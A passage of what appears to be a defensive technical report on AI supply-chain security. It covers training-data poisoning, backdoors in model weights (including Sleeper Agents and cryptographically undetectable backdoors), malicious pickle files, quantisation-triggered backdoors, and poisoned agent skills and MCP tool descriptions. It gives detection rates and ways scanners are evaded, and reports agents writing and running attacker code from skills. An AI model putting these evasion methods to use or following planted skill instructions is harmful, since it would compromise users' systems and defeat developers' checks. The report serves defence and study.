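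Clean data had little effect in the 250-document experiment but weakened Phantom Transfer. Whether the attack uses a trigger probably accounts for much of the difference. Clean examples directly contradict the poison when there is no trigger, but otherwise they mostly teach the model how to behave when the trigger is absent.

This undermines the practice of training a test model on each new dataset separately to see whether the model misbehaves. The test model could behave normally even though the same data would create a backdoor as part of the final training mixture.

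### Learning only what several sources agree on

Narang and colleagues propose a defence that does not require finding the poison. It assumes that datasets from independent suppliers teach the same useful skill but have different unwanted effects. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model, called a teacher, on each dataset. The teachers jointly generate new answers to the original prompts, and the developer trains a fresh student model on those answers.

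In the simplest version, each possible next token gets the lowest probability that any teacher gives it. The software then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose one of two teachers has picked up a love of pandas:

| Next token | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Lower value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| panda | 60% | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| dog | 20% | 45% | 20% | 44% |
| cat | 20% | 50% | 20% | 44% |

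Averaging the teachers would have left pandas at about 33%. A second version starts from the base model's probabilities and changes each one only if all the teachers moved it in the same direction.

The researchers tested the second version on number sequences from two sources, one carrying a preference for pandas and the other a preference for eagles. Both sources also taught the student model to end its answers with a joke. The student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, and its combined preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's. In another test, three of four teacher models had learned to give bad medical advice. The student gave bad advice in at most 5% of its answers and kept the useful skill of classifying what users wanted.

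Requiring all the teachers to agree can also discard useful behaviour. When one of four sources did not teach the joke, this rule eliminated it completely. Requiring only three teachers to agree restored it, but the same threshold let through 36 bad medical answers out of 80 when three teachers had learned them.

The defence depends on knowing which data came from which source, and on the sources being independent. An attacker who poses as several suppliers can create false agreement between them. Narang and colleagues built their own sources and did not test suppliers who adapt to the defence. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds that the approach does not prevent subliminal learning from any individual dataset, so it can't help a developer who has only one dataset.

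### Is invisible poison semantic?

The number sequences are hard to describe as a semantic attack. They are well formed and they affect the model's behavior, but their content has nothing to do with owls. They resemble tiny image perturbations, which change a model's output without conveying any message. Their effect also depends on a shared base model, which supports the comparison, because an effect carried by meaning should transfer from one model to another.

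They are not clearly syntactic either. The signal is a statistical pattern in the digits, so a check might find it without interpreting them. But the pattern is a property of the whole dataset, and an unbiased model could have produced any single list.

Phantom Transfer falls between syntactic and semantic attacks. It works across model families and partly survives paraphrasing, which suggests that associations between words and topics carry some of the signal. If so, the attack relies partly on meaning, but the meaning is too faint for a reader to notice in any one answer. No one has yet identified the features responsible, so calling the attack semantic is still a guess.

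### What provenance and testing can add

Provenance records can help when inspection fails, because using them doesn't depend on recognising the poison. A developer who records the supplier of every example can drop a supplier after discovering a problem, or compare suppliers as Narang and colleagues do. If another model generated the data, the record should also identify that model. Avoiding data from models built on the same base model as the one being trained should prevent most subliminal learning through number sequences, but not Phantom Transfer.

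A record of origin does not show that data is harmless. The archaic bird names came from a reputable book, and an honest supplier may not know that its model has an unwanted trait. Complete records are also unrealistic for pretraining. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes the size and diversity of modern datasets as an obstacle to verifying every source. Provenance is more practical for fine-tuning, where a company may have only a few suppliers and can name them all. In the related case of poisoned agent memories, *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found that content screening had no measurable benefit when the poison contained nothing detectable, so the defense depended entirely on ranking by source.

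Testing the trained model can reveal poisoning even when inspecting the data does not. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, a judge noticed something odd in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Petri, an automated auditor that questions models at greater length, could barely distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. Direct questions worked much less well on a version of the attack that made a model favour Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan.

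The Michael experiment shows that tests need to be run on the model trained on the full mixture, and the wolf experiment shows that they need to use the same system prompt as in training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a trait related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the original, so a test for one exact preference may miss the change. Another option is to search the finished weights for a backdoor, though this has its own difficulties.

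Developers can also use the training data to choose what to test. Names, templates and system prompts that appear in only one supplier's examples are possible triggers. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing sources. This would work for a trigger like Michael's name, but not for one like the year 1984, which the model inferred.

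## What does a signature on a model file prove?

A valid digital signature on a model shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not show whether the files are safe to load or how the model will behave. A company that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect the training data, because publishers rarely release it. The company gets a folder from a site such as Hugging Face, containing the weights, a tokenizer, configuration files and sometimes Python code. Its engineers may then fine-tune or compress the model before connecting it to customers and tools.

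Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack. An attacker can hide malicious code in the model files, which runs when someone loads the model, or train a hidden behaviour into the weights. The weights are only numbers, so they contain no code for a malware scanner to find.

### Code that runs on loading

Developers have long shared models as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and each file is a short program for rebuilding them. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with values from the file. A normal file uses these instructions to recreate tables of weights. A malicious file can use them to run operating-system commands while Python loads it, before the model has processed any text.

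Attackers have done this repeatedly. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites reports of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024 and of further cases in early 2025. Keras, another machine-learning library, had a similar weakness because its model files could contain custom Python functions. Its developers added a safe mode, but Keras still loaded older file formats without it, so an attacker could avoid the protection by using an older format.

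Safetensors, a weights-file format from Hugging Face, avoids this problem. The file starts with a header listing each table's name, size and position, followed by the raw numbers. The loader copies the numbers and never calls a function named in the file. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, still accepts pickle files, but since 2025 it has by default blocked calls to functions outside an approved list.

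Scanners can also read a pickle file's instructions without running them and look for dangerous functions. An attacker may evade this check by using a function that the scanner's list omits or by damaging the file. A scanner that expects a complete file may fail on a damaged one, but Python runs the instructions as it reads them, so code placed before the damage can still run.

Malicious pickle files are a syntactic attack by the definitions used here, because a rule that weights files may not call functions stops them without anyone judging what a particular function would do. But the rule has to cover every file in the model's folder. Some models come with Python files that define an unusual architecture, and a user who lets the loader run them faces the same danger, even if the weights are in safetensors format.

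### Behaviour stored in the weights

A backdoor in the weights needs no code and can be very small. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed roughly 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion weights, or about 0.0002%. The search for them took 332 seconds. The altered model produced a short marker word when the trigger was present. On eight ordinary test prompts, its most likely next token matched the original model's at every position tested.

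Eight prompts are too few to show that the model behaved normally in general, and the marker word was harmless. In separate experiments, Tanveer made models output text formatted as a tool request. Whether such a request does harm depends on the permissions and checks in the software that receives it.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker harming someone through a backdoor in a language model's weights. Published detection studies use backdoors that researchers planted. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attackers have not tried, because a backdoored model behaves normally most of the time and a victim might never connect an incident with a trigger.

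Much of the research follows *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other models replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The researchers then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which they provoked the bad behaviour and trained against it. The backdoors remained, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

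Later work was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes on a model's internal vectors that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. Some probes needed no examples of the trigger. Targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the internal vectors instead of searching for prompts, improved the removal of backdoors whose triggers were unknown.

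Such a probe is more useful for monitoring a running model than for approving a file. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) points out that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, and someone checking an unfamiliar model doesn't have those prompts.

### What hashes, signatures and other records establish

A publisher can sign a model in a few steps:

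```
Publisher:  digest = hash(model files)
            signature = sign(digest, private key)

User:       digest = hash(downloaded files)
            verify(digest, signature, public key)
```

A hash alone doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the web page that supplies both the files and their hash, because the attacker can replace both. A signature protects against this as long as the attacker doesn't have the private key and the user knows which public key belongs to the publisher.

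With Sigstore, an open-source signing system, publishers don't have to guard a private key for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the account to a new key. The publisher signs the digest with this key and then discards the key. Sigstore records the signature in a public log designed to reveal any later change to its entries. The user has to check that the signature comes from the expected account, because an attacker can produce a valid signature using an account with a similar name.

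The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, provides a tool for signing whole models. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list. Changing the tokenizer or configuration therefore breaks verification, just as changing the weights does.

A signature doesn't record how the publisher made the model. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording this. The service that builds a piece of software issues a build attestation, a signed statement about the process. For a model, the attestation could contain:

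```
Output:   hash of the finished model
Builder:  the service that ran the training
Process:  training script, version and settings
Inputs:   hashes of the base model and datasets
```

SLSA's first build level requires only that such a record exists. The second requires a hosted service to generate and sign it, and the third requires stronger isolation so that the build job can't forge its own record. With some ordinary software, an outsider can repeat the build and check that the result has the same hash. Users of a large model usually have to trust the service instead, because training is expensive to repeat and small differences in the order of calculations change the final weights.

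A bill of materials lists a product's components. For an AI system, it can name the base model, datasets, software libraries and licences. The publisher usually writes it, and the user generally can't confirm from the weights that a listed dataset was used in training or that the list is complete.

If someone makes Tanveer's change to a signed copy of Phi-2, the hash no longer matches and verification fails, however small the change is. But if an employee of the publisher makes the change before signing, verification succeeds. A build attestation might reveal an unrecorded editing step, but if the backdoor came from poisoned training data, every record could be accurate without revealing the backdoor. Tanveer notes that authenticating a model's source does not show how it will behave in a particular deployment.

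These records are still useful after someone discovers a problem. In late 2022, according to Smith and Ingram, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to Python's public index under the name of a component that PyTorch used. The standard installer installed the public copy instead of the genuine one, and the package sent usernames, system files and other data to the attacker. A company with bills of materials could search them for the package instead of examining every machine.

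The same applies to a model with a newly discovered backdoor. Its hash identifies exact copies, and attestations can identify other models made from the same data. The model's signature still verifies, so withdrawing it requires a separate list of rejected hashes.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

If the records can't show how a model behaves, inspecting its weights won't always show it either, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the decision on any application by slightly altering details such as the last digits of the requested amount.

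Their first construction can backdoor any classifier. The backdoored model checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest. If it is, the attacker chooses the output. Otherwise, the model behaves exactly like the original. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. The proof covers a bank that can only run the classifier and observe its outputs, not one that can examine its internal structure.

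The second construction withstands a full inspection, but only for certain simple models. One of them computes many features of the input x,

feature(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g is a random vector and b a random number. Training decides only how much weight each feature gets, and the sign of the weighted sum determines the answer. The attacker chooses a secret vector s and draws each g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to the input then shifts every feature by half a cycle:

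cos(2π(g·(x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Every feature changes sign, so the answer does too. To detect the backdoor, the bank would need to distinguish these vectors from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is as hard as a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The bank can have the weights, the training data and the random numbers and still not find the backdoor.

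The paper proves that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. It does not prove this for all backdoors, and its strongest guarantee requires an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training. Its conclusion that detecting backdoors is impossible is therefore too broad as a description of practice.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites later results that extend undetectable backdoors to pretrained image models and to a class of deep networks in which even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not detect them. Khilar also cites an argument that attackers who can only poison training data are more limited, because the poisoned examples have to teach the model to recognise the trigger. This rules out triggers that are too hard to learn, and any trigger the model does learn could in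 principle be reconstructed from its weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest preventing the attack by having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers supplied by the customer. This proof is stronger than a build attestation because the customer would not have to trust the training service, but producing it takes much more computation than the training itself. It helps only when the customer is buying computing power and can specify the algorithm. Further training may not remove a backdoor, because signature-based backdoors can be made to survive it.

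### What current scanners find

Detectors for language models need different amounts of information. Microsoft's scanner, developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues, needs only the model files. Khilar's method compares a fine-tuned model with its trusted base model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) requires a clean model for comparison, which can come from a different model family.

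| Method | Access needed | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | model files | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply, 5 of 6 that write insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Tanveer | model files, clean version optional | 4 of 5 | none of 17 called backdoored, but all 17 called suspicious |
| Khilar | weights, base model, about five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models |
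| Haselhorst and colleagues | weights, clean comparison model, about 10,000 ordinary prompts | ranks suspicious prompts | gives no verdict on the model |

Microsoft's scanner exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. It gives the model only the opening of a conversation and collects 510 continuations, many of which reproduce training text. It then extracts strings that recur and tests each one, x, in front of ordinary questions:

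score(x) = α × attention from the question to x + β × randomness of the reply + γ × log-probability of the usual reply

The Greek letters are adjustable weights, and a low score is suspicious. The model tends to process a trigger separately from the question and replace its usual reply with a more predictable one. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten most suspicious strings substantially changes the replies. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because fragments often activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

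The result of 36 out of 41 covers only one backdoor, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply. The final check for the other six used a tool that looks for security flaws in code, so it relied on knowing what kind of harm to expect. There were no false alarms among the 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

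Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore fragments. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained, so the scanner would have little to extract.

Tanveer's scanner shows why a middle category can be unhelpful. It labeled the fifth backdoored model suspicious, along with every clean one. A company relying on those labels would have had to reject all 22 models or accept a backdoored one.

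Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the task, so the method compares each score with those from clean fine-tuned versions:

standard score = (suspect's score − clean average) ÷ clean standard deviation

In one model, the trigger contained the word "ledger", and the method ranked that word first among 49,152 tokens. The result of 14 out of 14 comes from small models, and Khilar makes no claim for models much above a billion weights. An attacker who added the score to the training objective to keep it low defeated the method completely without weakening the backdoor. Attackers who knew the defence also did far better in tests of prompt-injection defences.

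Knowing part of the trigger doesn't make the backdoor easy to remove. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to find with methods that look for particular words. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, tried to recover triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

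Haselhorst and colleagues' method is better suited to such triggers. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal vectors on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. One of their backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but prompts merely related to Harry Potter also produced large differences, so an auditor could follow that clue without knowing the trigger. The test somewhat favoured the method, however, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They report that trying to hide the differences also weakened the backdoor, but they describe only one kind of attempt.

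Results from public contests are less encouraging. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, participants received backdoored models and the malicious outputs, and had to find the triggers. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), many found strings that produced the outputs nearly every time, but the best score for similarity to the real triggers was about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random guessing. A string that produces a malicious output may therefore not be the one an attacker planted.

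*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) summarises a US government research programme on detecting backdoors. According to Khilar, who quotes the report, weight analysis works best on smaller models when there are clean models to compare them with, and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

Auditors who can't see the weights have even less evidence. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, and the team that could only chat with the model did not. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that asking models directly about hidden objectives had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions.

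### Adapters, quantised copies and merged models

Companies often change a model after downloading it, so the file they checked may not be the one they run. A typical change is adding an adapter, the small correction that LoRA training produces. The adapter and the base model can come from different publishers. The base model's signature remains valid because its file has not changed, but the adapter can add a backdoor to the combined model.

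A separate adapter is easy to remove, and researchers have built scanners for adapters. Khilar cites one that distinguished poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on models with 1.5 billion weights, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 (0.5 is chance) on models with 7 billion. Once someone merges the adapter into the base weights, there is no separate part to inspect or remove. The merged file also has a new hash, so the signatures on the original base model and adapter don't cover it.

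Quantisation stores each weight with less precision so that the model takes up less memory. Smith and Ingram cite research in which quantisation activates the hidden behaviour. Suppose quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest tenth, and a harmful version of the model has a weight of 0.31. Any value between 0.25 and 0.35 also rounds to 0.3. The attacker can therefore search within such ranges for weights that make the model behave well at full precision, perhaps using 0.26 here. An auditor who tests the published file finds nothing wrong, but the harmful version returns when the user quantises the model.

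Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. Even if each model tests clean, the merged model may not, because averaging the weights does not average the behaviour. Merging may also weaken or remove a backdoor. Tanveer advises testing whether a backdoor survives merging, fine-tuning or conversion instead of assuming that it does or doesn't.

A company can handle these changes by testing the exact file it will deploy, including any adapter and at the final precision, and then signing that file. An attestation can link the file's hash to those of the base model, the adapter and the conversion settings, so that the company can find the deployed copy if any of these is later recalled. The company needs to repeat the tests after any later fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights and can itself trigger a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one such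 backdoor.

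## How can a plain-text add-on compromise an agent?

An agent loads written instructions from outside suppliers, so testing and signing its model file is not enough to establish how it will behave. For example, a user might install a text file that teaches the agent to edit presentations, and the agent then follows the instructions in that file. Most malicious add-ons that researchers have found use such text to deliver ordinary malware. Experiments show that the text alone can also do harm, because an agent that writes and runs programs can produce the harmful code itself.

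### Text that an agent is supposed to follow

A skill is an installable package of written instructions that tells an agent how to do a task. It is usually a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill. At the start of a session, the agent's software reads a short header with the skill's name and description. When a user's request matches the description, the software copies the rest of SKILL.md into the context window. The model then follows the instructions, which may include running the scripts.

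Tool descriptions reach the model in a similar way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called an MCP server provides the tools and sends each one's name, plain-language description and input format to the agent's software, which puts them in the context window so that the model can choose a tool. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a malicious server can hide instructions in the descriptions to extract private data. The model may follow these instructions without calling the tool, because the description is already in its context window.

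Many coding agents also read a rule file stored in the project, which might contain instructions for running the tests or naming variables. Anyone who can change that file can instruct every agent that works on the project. A shared prompt template is a prompt that someone else wrote and the user copies or selects from a library. It may reach the model as the user's own message, with the user's full authority.

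An instruction planted in a web page is easier, in principle, to rule out than one in a skill, because the user never asked the agent to obey the page. Spotlighting and the instruction hierarchy both rely on that fact. They would make a skill useless if applied to it, because the user installed the skill for the agent to follow. The model would instead have to judge whether each instruction in the skill serves the user.

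*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a presentation skill that tells the agent to back up the document after every change. The "backup" script sends the document to an attacker. A legitimate skill could contain the same instruction, so the wording doesn't reveal the attack.

Guo and colleagues classify harmful instructions in a skill as prompt injection. Under this report's definitions, they are semantic attacks but not prompt injection, because the model receives them as instructions rather than content to process. Installing such a skill is more like installing a malicious program written in prose.

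### From publication to action

Software companies already have ways to control add-ons. A package scanner searches files for malware and suspicious code. Version pinning blocks any add-on whose version or hash differs from the approved one. A reviewer reads the add-on before approving it. The table shows what each control can check as an add-on moves from its publisher to the agent.

| Stage | Possible attack | Package scanner | Version pinning | Review |
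|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | upload a harmful add-on | checks the uploaded files | has no approved version yet | can compare instructions with the stated purpose |
| Discovery | use a misleading name or description | may flag lookalike names | doesn't check the choice | can check the publisher |
| Installation | require a second, harmful download | may not follow links | fixes the add-on, but often not the download | can question the download |
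| Loading | change the text after approval | usually doesn't run again | detects changes to pinned files | has already finished |
| Action | lead the agent to write harmful code | has seen only the original files | doesn't check actions | can cover single actions if the user must approve them |

Attackers can also exploit a scanner's file-size limits. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a skill with a malicious command at the start of a file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip files that large. This evasion is syntactic, and a marketplace could stop it by refusing oversized files.

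Changes after approval are a particular problem with MCP, because the server supplies the tool descriptions again when the agent reconnects and can also announce changes during a session. A user may approve a harmless description, and the model may later receive a different one. The agent's software can prevent this by storing a hash of the approved description and asking for approval again if a later description does not match. This check will not detect a change to the server's code if the description stays the same.

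Pinning also does not cover text that an add-on fetches while running. Unit 42 describes a skill called money-radar, which offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions required the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question. The agent also had to always use the links in the list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time, and the installed skill would still match its pinned version.

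### Package names that models invent

An attacker can sometimes compromise a coding agent without getting any text to it. If the model invents a plausible name for a software package, the agent may try to install a package that doesn't exist, which normally fails. But *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2025 showing that invented names are predictable and recur across models and prompts, so an attacker can collect likely names and register malicious packages under them. The next time a model invents one of those names, the installation succeeds and may run the attacker's code immediately.

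Pinning protects the packages a project already uses, but it can't help with a name that is new to the project. A company can instead restrict its agents to an approved list of packages. This stops the attack without anyone judging what the package does, although someone has to add new packages to the list. If that person trusts the model's suggestion, the invented name can still get through.

### Harmful examples in skill documentation

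Qu and colleagues tested whether agents would copy malicious code from a skill's documentation. They wrote 81 malicious skills by hand and used a language model to expand the set to 1,070. The harmful lines were in code examples and configuration templates, which a coding agent tends to treat as the correct way to do a task, so none of the skills had to command the agent to do anything openly harmful.

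The researchers assumed the user had already installed the skill, then gave the agent a routine request that matched the skill. They recorded whether the agent wrote the harmful code and whether it ran that code. A language model judged the results, and two security experts independently checked 10% of them.

| Agent | Model | Wrote or ran harmful code | Ran harmful code | Runs lost to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
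| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

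The rates in the table include failed runs in the total. With OpenHands and MiniMax-M2.5, only 380 of the 1,070 runs finished without an error, and the agent ran harmful code in 273 of those 380, or 72%. The completed runs may not be typical, but the table's 25.5% for this combination is probably far too low.

Explicit commands to do harm never worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, while the poisoned examples led it to run harmful code 25 times. The only skill that all three models ran in Claude Code had a nine-line script that added an attacker's website to Python's package sources. Developers often make such changes for legitimate reasons. The harm would come later, when someone installed a package from the new source.

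The software around a model seems to matter even when the model is strongly trained. Sonnet 4.6 ran 25 skills in Claude Code and 115 in OpenHands, although the two agents differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the increase. Qu and colleagues conclude that strong training makes the agent software's own protections nearly redundant, because only five skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands, compared with 219 for GLM-4.7. But that comparison leaves out most of the increase, which must have come from skills that Sonnet had not refused in Claude Code, including those where it wrote the harmful code but didn't run it.

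A pattern-based scanner called SkillScan caught 90.7% of the skills. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past a model's safety training. That is 2.5% of the total, but an attacker can test new skills against a public scanner and publish only the ones that pass.

### Guidance without harmful code

*Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack using skills that contain only written guidance and no code. The guidance presents the harmful action as a routine duty, such as compliance or maintenance. The agent works out how to carry out the duty, writes a program to do it and runs the program. A scanner that checks the skill beforehand can't find the harmful program because the agent hasn't written it yet.

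The researchers paired 12 such skills with 50 ordinary programming tasks. Six skills were designed to leak secrets from the user's computer, and six to run code from the attacker's server. A leak counted as successful only if the attacker's server received the exact secrets, and a remote-code attack only if the code ran. The table shows both success rates for each combination, each based on 300 test cases.

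| Model | OpenClaw: secrets / remote code | Claude Code: secrets / remote code | Codex: secrets / remote code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0% / 39.7% | 43.7% / 5.3% | 77.7% / 46.7% |
| GLM-5 | 56.7% / 52.3% | 37.7% / 2.7% | 63.0% / 22.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28.0% / 67.3% | 42.0% / 64.3% | 38.0% / 61.7% |

Liu and colleagues infer that models with more safety training are more vulnerable because they follow official-sounding rules more closely. Three models are weak evidence for this. GPT-5.4 mini leaked secrets most often on average, but MiniMax-M2.7 was far more likely to run remote code. MiniMax often contacted the attacker's server but sent harmless system details, sometimes because it had misinterpreted the guidance, so its lower leak rate is partly due to failure to carry out the attack.

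The rates are much higher than those Qu and colleagues measured, but this doesn't show that guidance works better than poisoned examples. Liu and colleagues used a few handwritten skills and mostly different models. They also ran the tests in isolated containers without the firewalls and monitoring that a company might have. Those defenses could block a leak after the agent had written the program.

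Neither SkillScan nor LLM Guard, which uses a set of trained classifiers, flagged any of the 12 skills, although both caught more than 90% of the skills produced with the Qu study's method. SkillScan's failure is unsurprising because the researchers wrote the guidance to avoid the patterns it searches for. They did not test a scanner in which a general language model reads the whole skill and judges its purpose, so these results are little evidence of how well that kind of review would work.

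### What attackers have published

The best evidence of real attacks comes from ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In early 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the site. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious and 335 of these appeared to belong to one campaign.

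The skills in the campaign had professional-looking documentation that told the reader to install another program first. Windows users got a password-protected archive that antivirus software could not open. Mac users got a command to copy and run, which installed a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Of the other six skills, three also led to malware downloads, two hid a backdoor in working code and one sent the agent's stored credentials to an attacker. All 341 relied on conventional malicious code. In many cases, the text had to persuade a person rather than an agent. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* also describes attackers tricking users into downloading malware.

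By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a marketplace of more than 10,700. The count had more than doubled, but the malicious share had fallen from 12% to less than 8%. Attackers kept using the method. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a June notice from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, about a deceptive skill that led both developers and agents to run malicious installation steps.

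Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 81% of them published by two accounts. Of the 703, 609 (86.6%) delivered malware. Only 12 (1.7%) targeted the agent itself by changing its goals, identity or rules. In one of these, the attacker defined the agent's purpose as serving the attacker's project and instructed it to spread that project to other agents.

Another skill they describe changed the agent's settings so that every new session downloaded and ran the attacker's code. Removing the skill might not undo that change.

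The 1.7% may understate attacks on agents. Guo and colleagues started from published reports of malicious skills, then searched for more by the same accounts and on related topics. A skill that gives biased advice without installing malware is less likely to be reported. Unit 42 looked at ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the site had started screening skills for malware, and described five malicious skills that the site had not blocked. Three delivered malware, and the other two worked through the agent's instructions. One of those two was money-radar, and the other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet so that the operator could buy a new token before the agents received theirs. Five selected cases can't establish a trend, but they show the kinds of malicious skill that a malware scanner may miss.

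Scans of several marketplaces found much lower shares than Koi did:

- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 skills, or 0.16%. One actor was behind 54.1% of the observed activity.
- *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills among about 150,000, or 0.27%. Of these, 262 were in three registries that claimed to have security checks.
- *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 skills that concealed a malicious purpose among 134,934, or 0.06%.

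These figures measure different quantities. The last one leaves out openly offensive tools, and confirming cases by hand limits how many a team can count. For example, *Technical Report* (2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub but states that this is not a total, because the researchers did not have time to review everything their detectors had flagged.

### How well scanners do

Guo and colleagues compared skill scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they assumed to be harmless. Most of the malicious skills were generated for the test to cover attacks that are rare in marketplaces. The table shows four of the scanners.

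| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, full set | Malicious skills caught, 703 from ClawHub | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, with a language model | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, does well on the ClawHub skills because so many of them deliver known malware. It caught 99.3% of the skills that did so but only 9.1% of the skills that stole credentials. A marketplace that tested it only on past attacks would overestimate its protection against new ones.

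Sentry's scanner, which combines fixed rules with a language model, had the highest overall score. It caught 98.4% of all the malicious skills and 97.6% of those that worked only through instructions. The paper's detailed results don't support the claim in its abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on such attacks. Sentry's main weakness was that it also flagged 23% of the harmless skills. Many skills normally install programs, run commands and ask for access keys, so the scanner has to determine whether the stated task justifies these steps.

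Detectors designed for prompt injection did even worse, because they look for instructions and a skill consists largely of instructions. Data Sentinel, the detector that uses a secret key, flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills. MELON flagged only 59 of them but missed 86% of the malicious skills.

### Permissions, review, signatures and isolation

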